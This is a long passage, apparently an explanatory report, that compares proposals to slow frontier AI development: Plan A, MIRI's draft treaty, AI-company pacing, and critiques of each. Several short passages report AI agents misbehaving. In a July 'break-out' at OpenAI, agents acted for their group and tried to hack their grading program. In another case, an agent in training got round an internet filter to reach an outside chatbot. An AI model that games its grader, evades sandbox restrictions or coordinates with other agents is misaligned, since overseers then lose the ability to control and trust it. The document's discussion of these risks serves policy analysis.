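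Alexander adds that a delay also postpones the help that advanced AI might give against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers, a consideration missing from the main text. The longer a delay lasts, the lower the risk from AI becomes and the more these other risks accumulate.

A simple calculation shows how this leads to a limit. Suppose the risk from misaligned AI starts at 40% and halves with every four years of safety research, while each year of waiting adds one percentage point of other risks, including the collapse of the deal. The eleventh year of delay would remove about 1.1 points of AI risk, but the twelfth would remove slightly less than one point, so the best delay would be eleven years. It would be five years if waiting added three points a year, and nineteen years if it added a quarter of a point.

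These figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends on how stable the deal is and how fast the research goes, and nobody knows either. Alexander estimates that covert projects allow a little over a decade, the risk that the deal falls apart allows a decade or two, and cheaper training and the other dangers allow a few decades. So someone who trusts the deal to hold and believes a covert project would be much slower than the authors calculate has good reason to prefer a longer deal.

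### The continual learning dispute of 2031

The AI Futures Project works through one decision in detail to show how these parts would fit together. In its example, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning from its work after release. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice and begin to argue about it openly.

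Continual learning would be worth a great deal of money, since an AI system could learn its job much as a new employee does. But regulators rely on safety cases, which depend on studying a model before its release. If the model can pick up new abilities afterwards, those studies no longer describe it. Assessors might find in March that a model can't plan a cyberattack, and by June it could have learned how while working for a security company. Continual learning would also help any covert project.

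Chinese regulators think research on continual learning can go ahead, but American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban. Neither side can overrule the other, so the dispute goes to the American president, who telephones Xi Jinping. After they bargain, threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to ban continual learning if the United States does the same, and the two countries' regulators work out the details. The authors expect most disputes to end similarly, with a worldwide ban on any practice that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

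Transparency helps here, because without it American officials might have heard about continual learning only when a Chinese company began to sell it. But the early results are already public by the time anyone decides they are dangerous, so the ban stops legitimate companies from developing the method further without taking it away from a covert project.

### Settling disputes without a procedure

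The blogger 1a3orn (2026), in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan describes at length how governments would monitor compute and how each could destroy the other's, but it includes almost nothing about how governments would decide what companies may do with compute.

Agreements between countries usually replace some bargaining with rules. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, can use a dispute procedure, and the outcome is supposed to differ from what the stronger country could have forced on the weaker one. In the continual learning case, there is no procedure for settling a disagreement among regulators before it leads to a threat from a president.

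1a3orn thinks this would put governments off signing, because each would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy. That is a definite danger, accepted to avoid a vaguer one from AI. An official would ask how the two sides would settle a dispute before either used that power. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" in which their leaders threaten each other.

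The missing procedure also makes it hard to know whether the Consortium would decide well. In the story, it steers companies towards releasing AI that is bad at AI research, and it stops capabilities from rising at about the right moment. Nothing in its structure makes such choices likely, because bargaining power has little to do with good judgement about AI. 1a3orn doesn't think the gap is an oversight that would be easy to fix, because a voting rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

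One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify and still thought it had chosen well. The team would gladly add a better institution to the plan if somebody designed one, and might work on one itself later. In the meantime, the author wrote, a world with open research, in which each side could threaten the other's compute, would be better than the present one, even if governments had to improvise case by case.

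That may well be true of an existing deal, but it doesn't address 1a3orn's worry that governments would refuse to enter one on these terms. The wartime alliance that Kokotajlo often cites does show that rivals can work together closely without settled rules. But the United States and the Soviet Union were allies for less than four years and fought enemies they both recognized, while Plan A would have to last more than twice as long and address a danger that experts still argue about.

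Continual learning is also fairly easy to agree on, because both countries accept the same ban. The robot caps of 2032 would be harder. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that there is no obvious fair way to divide the permits. The United States would object if each country's cap depended on how many robots it already had, while an equal number per person would reduce China's lead. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer broadly supports Plan A but expects the caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, and suggests leaving them out of the original deal.

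Krier objects that Plan A gives officials too much control, while 1a3orn objects that it doesn't explain how officials would use that control. A written procedure for using it would partly answer both objections. The obvious time to write one would be during the long negotiation while training is halted, although companies would be pressing both governments to let them resume training.

### Which parts are hopes

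Richard Ngo, who helped criticise and improve Plan A during its development, has a broader complaint that he calls "Selective Optimism". According to thezvi, Ngo considers the scenario an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Many other readers had the same difficulty.

Plan A assumes a wise American president and forecasts that China would agree to the deal. 1a3orn can't tell whether the authors also predict that the powerful countries in the Consortium would make good decisions, or merely hope so. It is similarly unclear whether the influence of smaller democracies is supposed to follow from transparency and mutual threats or might just be luck.

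Anyone deciding whether to support the plan needs to know which events are goals that supporters can work towards and which are forecasts. For the forecasts, they also need to know how likely each one is and what would happen if it failed. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection arrives in time and about a 70% chance of a future with many AI systems of similar power. Both happen in the story. If the two were independent, the chance of both happening would be only about half, and the story also depends on many other things going right.

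Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts of the scenario from the realistic ones. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the authors wish they had kept the two apart better, but think the difficulty comes with the format. They still prefer a scenario to an ordinary policy paper, whose authors can avoid making any claim about the future. While writing the scenario, they also found that several ideas that looked good by themselves conflicted with other parts of the plan, and they had to choose between them. Writing a scenario is therefore a useful test of whether a plan is consistent, though a consistent scenario can still need a lot of luck.

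## The case for a full stop

Plan A begins with a halt to all new training runs. Supporters of a full stop would maintain that halt, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely. *AI 2040* calls this Plan S. Its best-known advocates work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. Four MIRI researchers wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out the idea as a treaty of fifteen articles.

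### Why stop instead of climbing slowly

Proponents of a full stop argue that nobody is close to aligning a superintelligence with present methods. MIRI points to easier problems that AI companies had failed to solve by 2025. Users could still trick frontier models into producing forbidden material, and the models sometimes lied or cheated on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. This evidence is indirect, because a model that falls for a trick wouldn't necessarily turn against people. But it suggests that developers can't reliably get the behavior they want even from systems they can test and correct repeatedly, and they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

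The drafters think a halt would be justified even if the risk were lower than they believe. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, which the drafters consider high enough. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Plan A would put expert-level AI to work on hard problems. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expects people who work on alignment with AIs to converge on wrong answers. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he says the honest answer is probably to "back off" from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen. A project meant to reach the next level of capability has a strong incentive to find a different answer.

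The drafters also argue that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while systems strong enough to do so are more likely to be dangerous. People would have to align the stronger systems first or get useful work out of them without being able to trust them. The drafters accept that automated alignment research might succeed if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but they consider relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

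Each rise in capability also brings a new chance of a fatal mistake, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If each step carried a 3% risk of catastrophe, for example, ten steps would carry a risk of about 26%. Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, accepts that his plan has a higher risk that someone misjudges a step and causes a disaster. Critics also doubt that dozens of companies would apply safety methods correctly for years, when some have already accidentally put training pressure on their models' written reasoning.

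A full stop only postpones these steps, since MIRI also expects people to build superintelligence eventually. Supporters of a stop hope that people will understand AI well enough by then to make each step much safer. If people learned little from decades of research on weak models, taking the steps later would be about as dangerous as taking them sooner.

### A simpler rule

Supporters also think a halt would be easier to define and enforce than a controlled ramp. One supporter reduces it to a single rule: train no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Under a controlled ramp, regulators would have to repeatedly distinguish good safety cases from bad ones while companies pressed them to approve the next model.

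One critic of Plan A illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the data has also made the model smarter, and that the paper leaves out important details. They write to the American regulator, which has a staff of 200 and is also dealing with complaints about biased models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator has discussed this with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, there are hints from new tests that the method may make models more likely to scheme. The president then has to persuade other leaders to give up a method that everyone already uses.

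This is a messier version of the continual learning dispute in Plan A, where outsiders quickly see what the new method is and why it matters. The critic thinks such regulation might slow algorithmic progress by half at most.

Under a halt, inspectors would mainly have to detect large training runs. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so inspectors could limit data centres to slow cables. Checking that a finished model isn't doing forbidden research is much harder. The drafters set that problem aside because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. AI systems have since taken over more of that research, so a halt starting now would need closer supervision of existing models than the draft provides.

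### What the draft agreement would ban

The draft agreement measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but inspectors can't measure that before a model exists.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
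| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

Companies have already trained models above the limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had taken more than ten times the limit. People could keep using these models, but developers would have to train new ones on a smaller scale. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

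Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university laboratories but very few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training.

Better algorithms would soon weaken this protection. The drafters cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, developers would need 1/243 as many operations, and the 16 chips could finish the two-year training run in three days. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

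The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might explore a different kind of AI without attracting much attention.

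### How countries would enforce it

The draft has a written procedure for disputes, which Plan A lacks. A country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that didn't settle the dispute, an Executive Council could order a surprise inspection, restrict the country's AI work or call for sanctions.

The council's weakness is that it would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus. As written, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities or a finding that it had cheated. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft expects both to use from the start. The procedure partly addresses 1a3orn's complaint about Plan A, but it is least useful in a dispute between the United States and China, the two most important countries.

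Countries outside the agreement would also have to obey its central ban. The drafters estimate that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps two years before someone else caught up. Members could therefore impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facilities involved.

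The halt has no end date. The drafters think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require a long record of solved alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and an internationally monitored project to use them. A country could leave earlier by giving twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to remove its means of building superintelligence.

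### Dismantling the chip supply chain

MIRI's draft lets existing AI chips keep running, so a country that broke the agreement could resume training quickly. One critic of Plan A proposes to prevent this by dismantling the industry. China, the United States and its allies would destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print the circuits. They would also destroy the equipment used to build those machines, and disperse the engineering teams so that their shared knowledge was lost.

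If the deal then failed, the critic estimates that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier AI again, which would give diplomats time to revive the agreement. MIRI's drafters give a similar figure of a decade or more. They decided to keep the chips because people benefit from the AI that runs on them, and because they think inspectors can monitor how the chips are used. Another commenter would restrict the manufacture of advanced chips in general, but concedes this would be politically harder because it would affect all computers.

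One of Plan A's authors thought that dismantling the AI chip industry might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about covert projects. A covert project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter little under Plan A, because legal projects would have far more, but it might have a great advantage if the chip industry were gone. By 2040 it might have improved its algorithms enough to be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart.

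The critic replied that AI chips probably wear out after about five years, and a covert project would have no factory to make replacements. Even if the project built a very capable AI, the critic argued, that AI would have few data centres or robots to take over, whereas Plan A would fill the world with both. The reply depends heavily on the five-year lifespan, which the critic offered only as an impression. A project that could keep its chips working for fifteen years, or make a few new ones, would be much more dangerous.

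### Restricting what researchers know

The commenter who wanted to confine advanced AI research to people with security clearance would prefer that governments close the AI companies and make it illegal to fund AI research, teach it or train for it. Short of that, the commenter would welcome any limit on sharing discoveries, because more efficient algorithms would undermine controls on data centres.

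In the commenter's version, China and the United States would permanently station officials and researchers in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn about any dangerous algorithm and could each run it in secret. The commenter agreed that this would probably end in disaster too, and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem because it bans the most dangerous research as well as its publication, so there should be fewer discoveries to hide. The draft compares its rules to American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. It acknowledges that American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

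### What people might do with 25 years

Some supporters want to gain 25 years or more. One person who worked on *AI 2040* would also accept a variant of Plan A that lets algorithms improve but severely restricts the supply of compute. He expects this variant would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The most ambitious use of a long halt is to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers can eventually work on alignment. One advocate compares building superintelligence now to making an irreversible life decision while drunk. A researcher who once had high hopes for adult gene editing now thinks it would need major breakthroughs, and he considers altering the genes of embryos more promising than enhancing adults. He expects the embryo methods to work within a couple of decades. But if the first children were born twenty years from now, they would be only five at the end of a 25-year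 halt. A plan that relied on them would need a halt of at least forty years.

One of Plan A's authors is also unsure that higher intelligence would help. Enhanced scientists might race to superintelligence faster, and many of the people racing now are already very intelligent. The author gives equal weight to less exotic improvements, such as better public debate, reliable lie detectors and a rule that developers must prove their systems are safe.

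The critic who would dismantle the chip industry expects a long halt to help even without a special programme. Europe became far more peaceful and democratic in the century after 1926, and the United States and China might one day trust each other as France and Germany do now. The comparison is encouraging, but the same century included the Second World War, and an AI agreement would have to survive whatever happened during the halt.

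### If the halt breaks down

Plan A expresses considerable sympathy for a full stop. Lifland ranks it well above racing, sabotage or a slowdown by one company. His preferred version would last at least three to five years, and capability would then rise much more slowly than under Plan A.

Their main objection is that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. Lifland compares the two approaches if the deal failed after three years. Under Plan A, people would have spent part of that time using better AI for alignment research and decision-making. Under a full stop, they would have had three more years to think, but with much less help from AI. He also guesses that a halt is more likely to fail than Plan A, because better AI could help create technologies that stabilise the agreement, though he recognises that AI progress could also destabilise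 it.

Dismantling the supply chain is the strongest answer to this objection, since a broken agreement wouldn't lead straight back to a race. That answer doesn't apply to MIRI's own draft, which keeps the chips. The twelve months' notice would help only if a country that had decided to build superintelligence still gave notice before leaving.

A reply in the LessWrong discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* goes further and argues that no ban on AI progress could last for millennia, so the world would eventually face the same choice again. MIRI isn't asking for a ban that long, but even a 30-year halt would have to outlast many American governments and probably several Chinese leaders. Lifland would want to resume within roughly 30 to 100 years even if the deal were very stable, because the other risks of a long delay would keep adding up.

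*AI 2040* says that people should prefer a full stop to the extent that they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI would either add little to safety or bring risks greater than its benefits. It says they should prefer Plan A if they expect the deal to be unstable and think raising capability early would be both helpful and safe.

Two harder combinations remain. If the deal is stable and AI is useful for safety research, there is less need to hurry, and Lifland thinks the two plans would be close in value. If the deal is unstable and AI doesn't help with safety research, an ordinary halt would run out of time and Plan A would add danger without solving alignment. Dismantling the chip industry is most attractive in that case, because it would gain time even after the agreement failed.

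Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he doesn't think an attempt would necessarily be fatal. It might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to a full stop, which he thinks has a chance of success. They would have to recognise the warning signs and halt AI progress partway through, while it was still profitable. He thinks people would manage this only if they were especially competent and lucky.

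## The case for pacing led by AI companies

AI companies could begin to slow down without waiting for a treaty, since a chief executive can postpone a training run immediately. Under pacing, developers would keep training better models but limit how fast capability rises, and governments would help where companies can't act alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes to gain a year or two this way. Plan A and MIRI's treaty aim to gain much more time, but both need the American and Chinese governments to agree first.

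### The open letter

The July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed that many people inside the companies wanted this option. Its signatories believe no single company or country can slow down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains, so they asked the US government to support an international effort.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories as of the day the letter appeared, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories named by Fortune (2026) include Amodei, several of his co-founders, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

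These people signed as employees, so their signatures did not commit their companies to anything, but OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, it said that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it. This wording left OpenAI free to decide when that point had come. OpenAI also offered to help the US government and other developers prepare.

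In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to start working together at once. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out a fuller plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the July break-out at OpenAI, in which the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

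He saw little point in a pause in 2023. The models of the time could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, though their order could change. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

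Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Six METR researchers have had such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They should be able to learn much more than METR could from its written questions.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is a likely obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work on a law.

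The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei would meanwhile keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. His offer is harder for China to accept than Plan A's, because he asks China to cooperate while the United States tries to stay ahead, whereas Plan A offers a ceiling that rises equally for both countries. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

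Other AI leaders answered quickly. Reece (2026) records in *Pacing the frontier* that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise was the most concrete reply, and it concerned the step that would slow a company down least.

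### The pauses of 2026

By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had already stopped some of their work. Altman said that the July break-out had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company was also moving resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

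Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It ended that training run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards.

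No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

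Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and may delay it further if the safeguards aren't ready. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and began to train its most sensitive models on chips that few employees can access. Smaller research projects continued, and these will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

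These episodes show that companies will accept a delay of some weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports Altman saying that moving resources to safety would be costly but worth it. Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic's shares rose by 5% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after they went on the market.

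The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies can coordinate. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and three of the four pauses came after something had gone wrong. Amodei had urged every developer to act as if the July incident had happened to it, which would have meant several companies stopping together. A six-week delay is also short, since a company would need about nine of them to gain a year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for.

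Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic released two new Claude models in the month it announced its delay. Releases are a poor guide to whether a company is pacing, because it may have finished training the models some time earlier. An outsider would need to see Google's training schedule to know whether it had slowed down.

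### Waiting periods and common limits

In November, both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules that could apply to everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a federal law to slow development. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it, and accept outside tests and embedded evaluators. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that didn't meet safety standards suited to its capability.

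The most unusual part would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to make the next generation more capable. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

With a 90-day wait, no model could help improve its successor until three months after its own training. However fast the AI systems worked, there could be at most about four generations a year in which each model helped build the next, or 26 with a 14-day wait. Older models could continue doing capability research in the meantime, so progress wouldn't stop. But people would have a guaranteed period to study each new model before the company's research came to depend on it.

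Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is developing a replacement for the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Pachocki would base the ceiling partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. He expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

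Perplexity is harder for companies to manipulate than ordinary tests, which they can train a model specifically to do well on. But comparing companies by perplexity is difficult, partly because their models divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token.

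Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens, its error per token is about 0.92. If the other divides it into 160, its error per token is 0.75. If the companies had agreed to stop once error per token fell to 0.80, the second would have to stop while the first could continue. They could avoid this by dividing the error by the number of letters, which is the same for every model. They would still need to agree on a text, and perplexity would not measure the capability a model gains by learning to reason step by step.

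Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman supported the proposal, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman has also described to staff three pacing proposals the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree.

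### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

One existing arrangement that companies and governments could build on is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, outside auditing and oversight by a committee of each company's board.

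Outside auditing would make a later limit easier to check, but none of these measures restricts how fast a company improves its models. The accord is also voluntary and commits the signatories to nothing, as Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026) points out, so a company could withdraw without breaking any law.

The dialogue with China is at an earlier stage. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human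 control.

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Warnings and shared test methods would put officials in regular contact, which Kokotajlo considers essential to Plan A, and a government that wanted to propose a limit would know whom to contact. Neither measure would require either country to train models more slowly.

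### If a rival keeps racing

Voluntary pacing may last only while the main rivals take part. Axios likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. Some invented scores for one of two companies show the problem (higher is better).

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
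|---|---|---|
| The company paces | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

Whether its rival races or paces, the company scores one point more by racing. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had paced.

Embedded evaluators would make secret racing harder, but only at companies that let them in. Suppose the scores are for one month. A company that races in secret gains an extra point each month, but once its rival finds out and races too, it scores two points a month less than if both had kept pacing. If evaluators expose it after one month, it is worse off by the end of the second. If nobody finds out for a year, it stays better off for another six months, which might be long enough to win the race.

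A law would change the scores. If racing brought a penalty worth two points, the company would score higher by pacing than by racing, whatever its rival did. Such a law is Amodei's main answer to the objection. He thinks only a law can make the whole industry comply, and UA.News reports that he considers voluntary measures by individual companies insufficient. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may improve the chances of such a law, though Trump could veto it.

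Until then, Amodei relies partly on what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for embedded evaluators, who delay a company only a little. It is less likely to work for a year's delay, since a recruit who wants to work on the best models might choose the company that didn't wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and that this encourages others to race too.

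An American law still wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, less than the year or two he hopes to gain. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies would catch up after 18 months, and the slowdown would have gained nine months by then.

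The United States would have to slow Chinese progress by about an eighth to gain a full year without losing its lead, and by nearly a third to gain two years. Amodei thinks export controls and better protection against theft would help preserve the lead, and Kokotajlo's view that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress lends this some support. But tighter controls would also give China more reason to build its own chips and less reason to join the third step.

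## The case against a coordinated slowdown

Plan A, MIRI's draft treaty and Amodei's pacing plan all assume that AI could become dangerously capable within a few years. Some critics reject that assumption. Others accept it but think that a slowdown would give away a lead that democracies need, that governments would never agree to one, or that it would give states too much power.

### Doubts about what superintelligence could do

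Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found *AI 2040* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. In a reaction that thezvi reproduces, he describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. He finds it hard to have a useful discussion because each view is so intuitive to the people who hold it.

Lee doubts how much intelligence can achieve, whenever it arrives. The economics blogger Noah Smith offered some support for this view in September 2026, writing on Noahpinion that superintelligence was "certainly here" and yet the world had hardly changed. But Smith uses the word "superintelligence" loosely. Current AI doesn't yet beat the best human experts at virtually every task, so its modest effects are weak evidence about the effects of an AI that could.

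thezvi admits that he hasn't found an argument that persuades people like Lee, and he agrees that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A. A better reply is that some dangers don't require omnipotence. Amodei's fear of a swarm that hijacks computers across the internet requires only AI that is very good at hacking and hard to supervise. Someone who shares Lee's view could therefore support a short delay to improve security and still reject a ten-year treaty.

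### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded on 80% of tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was much like the other months. Benchmark scores suggested that a model of that period should handle tasks of about four hours at the same success rate, and *AI 2027* had forecast 11 hours. Naam accepts that the tasks aren't directly comparable, but a 16-fold or 44-fold gap is hard to dismiss.

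Suppose a four-hour project consists of sixteen 15-minute steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it will get the whole project right only about 3% of the time. This is too pessimistic, because real models can catch some of their own errors, but it shows why Naam doubts that they could work alone for weeks. But as models improve, researchers may give them vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

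In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the feedback loop would need to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if a company added no more staff or chips. They divide the loop into three links and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score.

| Link | Estimated strength |
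|---|---|
| More research effort improves algorithms | 10% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient |
| Better algorithms make AI more capable | Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points |
| More capable AI adds to research effort | Unknown |

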